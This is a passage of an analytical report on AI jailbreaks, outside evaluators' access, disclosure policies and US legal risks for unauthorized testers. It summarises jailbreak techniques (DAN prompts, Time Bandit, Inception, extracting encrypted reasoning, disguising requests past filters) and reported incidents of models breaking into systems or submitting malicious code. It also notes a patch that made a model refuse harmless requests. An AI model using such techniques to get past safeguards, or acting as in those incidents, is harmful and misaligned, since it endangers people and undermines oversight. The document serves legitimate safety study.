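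Evaluators can also use an unguarded model to judge jailbreaks. AISI calls a universal jailbreak strong if the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A hobbyist usually has no such model for comparison, so they can't easily tell whether the jailbreak has degraded an answer.

A company can also share the scores its classifiers give to each message. These show a tester which safeguard stopped an attack and how close the attack came to succeeding, while a hobbyist sees only a refusal. Logs would probably have settled the argument over whether Fable 5 wrote the answers in Pliny's screenshots. A tester with permission can also ask about nerve agents repeatedly without losing their account.

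Official and contracted evaluators can also question a company's staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report, written answers and interviews with employees. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI models could cause catastrophes, could therefore ask a further question when an answer didn't satisfy it, as Bovens expects a forum to do.

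Sometimes a company finds a problem by preparing for outside evaluators. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, because a testing partner's mistake had connected it to the open internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

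### What the UK institute found

AISI has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The report came out in December 2025 (UKTN, 2025) and covers models released up to October of that year, so it doesn't include Fable 5 or its rivals.

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two unnamed systems released six months apart. The older system took them 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

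The comparison probably overstates how much harder the work became. On the older system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. On the newer system, the expert had to invent a new attack. The newer system is still a real improvement, because the old attack evidently wasn't enough to break it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours, and notes that its measure doesn't cover whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

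Two systems can't show a general trend either, and AISI found that progress was uneven, with some recent systems still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of AISI put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company can therefore truthfully cite its biological safeguards even if an expert could quickly get past most of its other refusals.

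Smarter models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a test of science knowledge with their resistance to attack and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, a weak safeguard is largely the company's choice, and it is fair to hold the company responsible for it.

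Hours of expert work may also be a less useful measure now. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, the cost of running it matters more than how long an expert stays interested.

Participants in Anthropic's bounties took much longer on average to find universal jailbreaks than the seven hours AISI needed. Better access might explain the difference, but so might better testers or a weaker target, and AISI doesn't say which systems it attacked. It wrote the report to describe trends, not to compare developers, so a customer can learn from it that some companies' safeguards are poor but not which companies they are.

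### The American verdict on Fable 5

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5. CAISI tested the model's safeguards as they stood at launch and with the new classifier. According to Anthropic's post announcing the model's return, CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong.

This verdict comes from Anthropic's announcement, not from a CAISI report. It is believable, because CAISI is part of the department that had just banned the model and had no obvious reason to flatter its maker. It also makes the ban look odder, since the government had considered the launch version too weak to leave on sale. But Anthropic gave only the conclusion. Outsiders cannot compare it with AISI's hours or anyone else's count without knowing how long CAISI tried, which attacks it used and how many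 got through.

### Failures out of reach of a prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and judge their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

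A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached the people or systems that might have noticed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have gotten hired at one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided that Sonnet 5 didn't miss much. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, but now considers it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

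Anyone who attacked the public version of Claude during those eleven months was testing classifiers that worked. Even if the bounties had measured the classifiers' strength perfectly, they would not have revealed that 50,000 people were using Claude without them.

Access would not necessarily have exposed the lapse either. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. METR reviewed the section on automated research and had no particular reason to ask about contractors. A reviewer who starts from the company's own account of its risks can check the reasoning and the numbers, but may never learn of a problem the company hasn't noticed.

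An outside tip helped Anthropic uncover a related failure in April 2026, when it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models directly. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The source of the tip presumably knew something about the contractors that no jailbreaker could have learned from Claude.

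Prompting could hardly have revealed the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own models either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. They read the internal version of the report, which includes examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Partly because of those examples, they judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

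Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". None of this is about jailbreaks, but companies also rely on monitoring to catch misuse, and a chatbot user can't see whether anyone is monitoring the conversation or how well.

### What access costs

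Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. To its credit, it redacted nothing, and METR says that the changes it made after Anthropic's feedback were minor and did not alter its conclusions. However, the public would probably never have heard of a vetoed review, so published reviews are weak evidence of how freely evaluators can publish.

METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which used extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

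Confidential access hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It also noticed that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An outsider with only the summary would have had little chance of spotting the miscounted answer.

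Some critics still think the relationship is too close. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

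Gyges is right about the authority. A bank can't remove its supervisor for writing something unwelcome, whereas Anthropic could stop cooperating with METR. That doesn't make METR's findings worthless, since it has published several that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The risk is that over the years an evaluator becomes slightly more careful about what it writes, to keep its access, and that outsiders can't tell.

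Governments don't automatically have more power. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary. The companies see outside assessment mainly as assistance, and the Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for it: confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing expertise. These are all worthwhile, but a company can accept them without having to explain itself to anyone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

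The companies have some good reasons for attaching conditions. The version of a model that is ideal for testing is also the most dangerous one to share. During AISI's testing in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, running without its cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that after incidents like this in outside test environments, the company asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

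Secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and code, to check a draft of the August report. Its review noted that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less specific version. A Claude model is not an independent auditor, as the review acknowledged, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, praised the company for revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. The praise is deserved, but the public learned about the eleven-month lapse because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

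### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to write down the terms on which they should work. The AI Evaluator Forum established a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they discover. Companies then know in advance how an evaluator will handle a finding, and the public can notice if the evaluator keeps quiet for longer than it said it would.

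Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) is one attempt to meet the requirement. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses like ordinary security flaws. It generally tells the developer first and delays publication by at most 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of behavioral flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, because these may have no quick fix and publicity can help customers choose a safer product.

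Transluce's policy also gives companies that want time to repair their models a reason to treat testers decently. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbor (protection for good-faith testers).

But if Transluce signs a nondisclosure agreement to get privileged access, it may be unable to follow its own rules, and it promises only to honor their spirit as far as the contract allows. The 60-day limit is therefore least secure when an evaluator has privileged access. A company that wanted to support the standard could offer contracts that let evaluators follow those rules.

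### What amateurs add

Official teams depend on amateurs more than their reports might suggest. AISI broke one of the two systems it tested in 10 minutes because someone had already made the weakness public. Its finding that smarter models aren't reliably safer relied on attacks from the public competition it ran with Gray Swan. No institute could employ as many testers as such a contest attracts. A crowd also brings a wider range of languages, professions and odd ideas, which helps because a small monitoring model may not understand everything the main model understands, and its designers can't anticipate every gap.

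Amateurs also test the product that people use. AISI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed what the model would attempt without its classifiers, which is important to know, but customers don't get that version. Companies also keep changing the product after the official test by rewriting system prompts, adjusting classifiers and switching users to cheaper models. A careful evaluation of GPT-5 before launch could have missed all the failures that NBC News found in GPT-5-mini.

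Evaluators with early access can find a flaw before any customer does, but amateurs usually tell the public sooner. Pliny posted about Fable 5 a day after its release. Posting that quickly risks false alarms, as the dispute over Pliny's screenshots showed, but other people can at least check a public claim.

Evaluators who can publish freely can also name the companies whose models fail, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It reports that the cost of breaking the four models tested varied more than a hundredfold, with no universal jailbreak of the two strongest for less than an estimated $14,000. Seven months earlier, AISI had described the same kind of unevenness without naming the companies that were behind. Amateurs can seldom match FAR.AI's methods, but they too can name a company whose model fails without asking the company first.

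## What happens after a jailbreak is reported or published

In 2023 hundreds of people posted ChatGPT jailbreaks where OpenAI's staff could read them, and a group of researchers repeatedly tested whether the jailbreaks still worked. The researchers' records are the best early evidence on whether a company acts on outsiders' findings.

### How long the early prompts lasted

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They came from 803 accounts, and almost four in five of those accounts shared only one. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities".

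Small clusters of jailbreak prompts, which made up nine-tenths of the total, circulated for an average of 42 days. Large clusters averaged 208 days, probably because people copied the prompts that worked and dropped the rest.

A prompt can circulate long after it has stopped working, so the researchers also tested whether prompts worked. They combined five prompts from each of the eleven largest clusters with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering. They gave each combination five times to each of three successive versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

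| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered with no jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures without a jailbreak are high because some of the questions were about topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 seldom refused to discuss. When asked about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

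The June version resisted jailbreaks hardly any better than the March version, although the most widely copied family of prompts had been public since January. Five prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

By November, GPT-3.5 was only about a quarter as likely to answer a question if a well-known jailbreak was attached. It refused even to say what 1 + 1 is when the researchers attached a disabled jailbreak prompt. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized such prompts, which seems the best explanation. So OpenAI probably did respond to the published jailbreaks, but it took most of a year and didn't announce the change.

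The fix was also easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

The researchers also reported their findings to OpenAI, the developers of three other models, and FlowGPT, a website where many of the prompts appeared. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, though the researchers mention that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

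Later measurements suggest that old jailbreaks become less effective, but that others replace them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that prompts of the "do anything now" family, the most famous of 2023, had become less successful. Every AI product it tested could still be jailbroken, most of them by several methods. 0DIN's counts from June 2026 fit this pattern. Of the jailbreaks it knew about, 11 worked on the new Fable 5 and 130 on the older Opus 4.7. Releasing a new model may therefore do more to stop old jailbreaks from working than repairing models already on sale, although Anthropic may not have known about all 130.

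### The reports that went through CERT

David Kuszmar, an AI researcher, reported jailbreaks through the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT passes reports of security flaws to the affected companies, gives them time to respond, and then publishes a numbered note, but it can't make a company respond. It doesn't sell AI models and has no jailbreaking reputation to protect, so it is more neutral than the companies or the jailbreakers.

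In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note on a jailbreak known as Time Bandit. Kuszmar found the jailbreak, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

On April 25, the CERT Coordination Center published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It described two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' services with almost identical wording. Kuszmar had reported one, called Inception, which affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk.

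CERT had notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. Anthropic therefore had 50 days before publication and X had 17. CERT wrote in the note that various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its list of vendors includes a statement only from DeepSeek. For the other six companies it notified, CERT wrote that it had received no statement. It did not list Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Some companies may have replied privately or changed their products without telling anyone, but a customer can't tell from the note which ones did.

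DeepSeek's statement is an example of an answer that avoids the question. The company replied that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the report's example, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek's status on Inception then became "Not Affected", even though CERT still listed DeepSeek among the affected services and the company had never denied that the jailbreak worked.

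Kuszmar told his story to a wider audience in July 2026 with *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In it, he called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the safety of language models. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of his account on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, there were seven jailbreaks in total, which yielded Molotov cocktail recipes, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

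A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in late 2026, Kuszmar tried the Inception jailbreak again. He says that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude, and that Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

Retesting is one of the best checks an outsider can make. "Resolved" is a specific claim, and Kuszmar could test it with the prompts he already had, without Anthropic's permission or any new technique. By his account, even the crudest blacklist would have caught those prompts. OpenAI apparently used something similar in 2023.

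Still, the account is Kuszmar's alone, and it would be much stronger if CERT or another researcher repeated the test and recorded the model, the number of attempts and the answers. Even if it is true, "resolved" may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic may have fixed the Claude models of 2025 and then released new ones in which the fix no longer worked, because companies train each new model afresh. But a customer would reasonably take the word to mean that the problem had gone away for good.

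We also don't know whether the retest defeated Claude's strongest safeguards. Anthropic aims its strictest classifiers at cyberattacks and at biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so they probably don't cover a recipe for methamphetamine or a Molotov cocktail. That could justify giving the report a low priority, but not closing it as fixed.

Anthropic gave a detailed public reply to Pliny's screenshots and built a new classifier after the Amazon report. Kuszmar used the channel that security professionals recommend, but his report has had the fewest publicly visible results of the three.

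### Why a jailbreak is hard to patch

CERT's procedure was developed for software bugs. Somebody can usually point to the faulty code, the company can correct it, and other people can check the correction. A jailbreak may not come from a faulty line of code, because refusing is a tendency the model learned from examples. The usual remedy is to train the model on more examples.

*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* reports that companies have automated part of this work. OpenAI's GPT-Red model, for instance, looks for weaknesses in other models, and developers train new models to resist the attacks it finds and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no list is complete. Cui compares it to Bart Simpson writing the same promise a hundred times on the blackboard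 and then misbehaving anyway.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the UK institute's tests suggest that some safeguards have become much harder to beat. But Cui is right that blocking known attacks can't prove the next one will fail.

A filter in front of a model can be bypassed if it is less capable than the model. Quanta Magazine describes researchers who disguised forbidden requests in ways that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could interpret but their filters could not. Blocking one disguise doesn't remove that difference in ability. A company could use a filter as capable as the model, but running it on every message would be nearly as expensive as running the model itself.

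Some jailbreaks do have a straightforward fix. Willison describes researchers who recovered the private reasoning that models produce before they answer, which companies encrypt before sending it to users. All the models in a family shared one encryption key, so the researchers could give the encrypted text to the weakest model in the family and jailbreak it to recover the reasoning. All the companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the attack no longer worked. This report may have gone so much better than Kuszmar's because a company can stop sharing a key between models without retraining them.

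A patch can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as with the GPT-3.5 that refused to add one and one. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. A company could reasonably decide not to fix a minor jailbreak for this reason. It should then tell the person who reported the jailbreak that it won't be fixed, so that nobody mistakes a closed report for a repair.

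*CyberScoop's Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on the leading commercial ones. Anyone who finds such a jailbreak may need to warn companies whose products they have never tried, and each additional warning makes a leak more likely.

*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) shows how badly confidential reporting can go wrong even for ordinary software bugs. In August and September 2026, three teams reported serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. The flaws' official identification numbers leaked in October, the day before the fix came out. One of the teams posted a demonstration video by mistake, and Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in confidence, released it more than six hours early. Chainguard's chief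 executive said that after a researcher mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming, his team used an AI model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris concluded that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

Everyone in the PHP case was waiting for the same patch, but when a jailbreak has no clean fix, the people keeping it secret have no obvious date to stop. That helps a company that would prefer never to discuss the jailbreak, and is one reason some researchers want a shared reporting system for AI flaws.

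### Whether to publish

The most practical argument for publishing a jailbreak is that it gets the company's attention. A company loses very little by ignoring a flaw that only it and the finder know about. xAI removed Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk after users posted it, and began publishing its system prompts after the next scandal.

Some people who didn't want their jailbreaks fixed evidently tried to keep them private. Shen and colleagues found that one family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This was a sensible precaution, given what happened to the best-known public prompts that November.

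Other people can also learn from published jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues released their collection of jailbreak prompts, so researchers can try them on a new model and customers can try them before buying one. People who rely on a chatbot have an interest in knowing how easily its refusals can be bypassed, even if the company can't do much about it yet.

But the same openness saves attackers work, since criminals could also read about the published weakness that let the UK institute break one system so quickly. People do try to misuse these models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, work on conventional weapons and attempts at biological misuse.

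We can't tell from that how much public jailbreaks contribute. All but one of Anthropic's cases involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The stronger safeguards on Fable 5 may have deterred attackers, or Anthropic may have missed some of them. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only part of the period.

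The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends heavily on how the company can respond. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on it may remain useful for as long as anyone runs it. But a jailbreak prompt adds little for users who can remove the safeguards themselves.

Another worry is that dramatic jailbreaks frighten officials into banning useful models. Willison (2026) made a version of this complaint during the Fable 5 shutdown. He wrote that non-technical decision-makers had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

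The shutdown is a poor argument for secrecy, though, because it followed a private report. Alarming claims are harder to correct when few people can examine them. If the Amazon report had been public, security specialists could have tried its examples on other models that weekend and told officials what they found.

Even Pliny doesn't always publish. On July 24, 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it, despite having refused to join Anthropic's challenge unless the company opened its data. If the technique works on many models, withholding it keeps it away from people who would misuse it. But the public then has only Pliny's word, just as it has only Anthropic's word when the company cites its private logs. The claim can't count against any company until somebody else has tested the technique. Pliny could let CERT or an evaluator try it and publish only the result,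 including the names of the models that failed.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, whose policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws, avoids a single rule for everything. It counts something as a security vulnerability, which normally earns the developer advance notice, if it meets three conditions:

- people widely agree that it is undesirable;
- malicious people could soon do concrete harm with it, because it gives them meaningful uplift;
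- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify, such as universal jailbreaks and failures involving dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Most other failures count as behavioral flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to users in mental distress.

One question Transluce asks about a behavioral flaw is whether keeping it quiet for a while would make the public safer. Grok's instruction to protect Musk would have been an easy case, because publishing it didn't help criminals, and anyone who used Grok to follow the news had good reason to want to know at once.

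Universal jailbreaks belong with security vulnerabilities because of the harm they could do, but they often fail the third condition, since many have no specific fix. Transluce lists them there anyway, which seems right, since the developer can at least watch for the technique, warn other companies or suspend accounts that use it. But there may never be a complete fix, so the 60 days that Transluce normally allows are a limit on how long the public has to wait rather than the time needed for a full repair.

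Two of the exceptions allow Transluce to leave out details that would mainly help attackers, particularly when the flaw is in a downloadable model that nobody can patch, and to give the developer more detail than the public. NBC News had done much the same earlier when it sent its findings to OpenAI and kept the prompt out of its article.

Transluce may also withhold some of the attack prompts from the developer so that it can use them later to test the fix. This is a good way to detect the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, because a developer that has only blocked the reported prompts will fail a test with the withheld ones. Kuszmar says that Claude failed even the easier test, which uses the reported prompts.

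A hobbyist could do nearly all of this at no cost, by writing to the company, noting the date, holding back a few prompts and publishing after 60 days. Retaliation is a bigger problem for someone working alone. Transluce will keep working if a company closes one of its accounts, but a hobbyist who loses an account may have no other way to check whether the company fixed anything.

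## Legal risks for people who test AI systems without permission

Almost every jailbreak is a breach of contract, because companies forbid their customers to get around a model's safeguards. It is much harder to say when a jailbreak is also illegal. That depends on whether the tester had a right to use the model at all, on what the model produced, and on laws that mostly predate chatbots.

### Terms of service and lost accounts

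A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. The terms of service make that policy part of the contract, so the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it and could in principle sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibit jailbreaking even when the aim is to make the system safer.

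In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the companies' rules still didn't allow a researcher to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Longpre and several others who wrote the earlier paper also wrote this brief, so it isn't independent confirmation.

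The companies ban unauthorized testing because it is hard to distinguish from criminal use. A tester and a criminal might both ask for ransomware five times in an evening, in much the same words. But a company that closes both accounts also loses the tester, who might have reported the flaw.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or what the testers had done to prompt them.

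The paper describes only one case in some detail, that of the artist Reid Southen, who is also one of its authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

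Of the seven developers, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of having an appeals process. A professional researcher may need the same account for other work, so a ban over one experiment can halt other projects too. The threat of a ban therefore deters researchers even if the company seldom carries it out.

Lawsuits over breaches of AI developers' terms of use are rare. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no developer had yet sought money or a court order for a breach, although some had suspended accounts. Developers hadn't even sued people who used their image generators to make fake intimate pictures of others, though they could hardly have hoped for a more sympathetic case.

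Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies would win lawsuits against people who break their terms of use. The companies probably don't own copyright in what their models generate, and some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. This argument helps someone who trains a rival model on ChatGPT's answers more than it helps a jailbreaker, because a ban on bypassing safeguards restricts how a customer uses the service and has little to do with copying. A company that sued a jailbreaker would have the more practical problem of showing that the prompts had caused it any loss.

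The terms also bind only people who have agreed to them. A reporter who just writes about a jailbreak that somebody else posted hasn't broken a contract, but one who tries it out first, as NBC News did, probably has.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a critique from the digital-rights group EFF. The Act forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue. Congress largely left the courts to decide what counts as authorization.

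The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had agreed to look something up for pay in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* explains that the Court held, 6–3, that he had not violated the Act. The justices asked whether the "gates" to a part of a system were up or down. Someone who enters a part that is closed to them is hacking, but someone who is allowed to enter it is not, even if they use it for a forbidden purpose.

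This helps jailbreakers, because a company can't turn every breach of its usage policy into a federal crime. But the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a rule in a contract. Its reasoning was also about files, folders and databases, and a chatbot doesn't divide neatly into those.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar try to apply the decision to prompt injection, their term for prompts, including jailbreaks, that make a model act against its designer's wishes. Their answer depends on what the tester does.

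| What the tester does | Unauthorized access? | Damage to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into a model they have no right to use, and extracts information | Almost certainly | Unlikely, but the company might claim the cost of responding |
| Uses their own account to extract information | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Uses their own account in a way that disrupts the service or corrupts answers for other people | Unclear | Likely |
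| Hides instructions in a web page or email that somebody else's AI system then reads | Less likely, because another person unknowingly does the accessing | Depends on the effect, and intent is hard to prove |

Most jailbreakers are in the second row, where *Van Buren* can be read either way. Some passages suggest that a person has to enter a closed part of the system to break the law, which someone typing prompts into the usual box hasn't done. Albert and colleagues compare this person to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the people inside into telling him a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an off-limits area is enough, however the person gets it. On that reading, a jailbreak that defeats a filter could be illegal, which Albert and colleagues consider plausible but far from certain.

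On the second reading, a system prompt fits the idea of information in a closed area quite well, because the company stores it and usually hides it. A recipe for methamphetamine that the model composes on request doesn't fit, because nobody had stored that text anywhere. A tester might therefore run a greater legal risk by extracting Claude's system prompt, whose disclosure Anthropic doesn't regard as a cybersecurity problem, than by getting dangerous instructions.

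The rules on damage are clearer. American courts generally don't treat the mere disclosure of information as damage, but they do count disruption. In one case, an appeals court found that a union had plausibly damaged a company's systems by swamping them with calls and emails. A tester is unlikely to cause damage in this sense by sending a chatbot a few hundred prompts, but might by running automated attacks fast enough to slow the service for others.

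Good intentions are no defense for a tester who had no right to use the system. Companies most often punish testers by banning them, and the obvious way around a ban is to open a new account under another name. A tester who does this can hardly argue that the company still allowed them to use the system, so a contract dispute could become a case of unauthorized access.

Other scholars disagree about how far the CFAA reaches. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. Henderson and Lemley expect the CFAA to be of limited use to AI companies. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* notes that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, attacks that hide instructions for someone else's AI to read can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access.

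A tester could also appeal to the First Amendment, since a prompt is usually ordinary English. In the nearest precedent, from 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to use the CFAA against students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The judge thought the authority was reading the law too broadly, but the two sides settled before the court issued an opinion.

### Lawsuits, and the word "hacked"

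No reported case seems to involve charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) solely for prompting a chatbot through one's own account. The closest case is a civil suit that Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024 against ten people it couldn't yet name. The company alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials and custom software to bypass the safeguards on its AI service and generate harmful images. The suit shows that a company will use the CFAA against people who bypass its safeguards, but it is a poor guide to ordinary jailbreaking. People with stolen credentials have no right to use the service, so a court could rule against them without deciding whether a jailbreak is unauthorized access.

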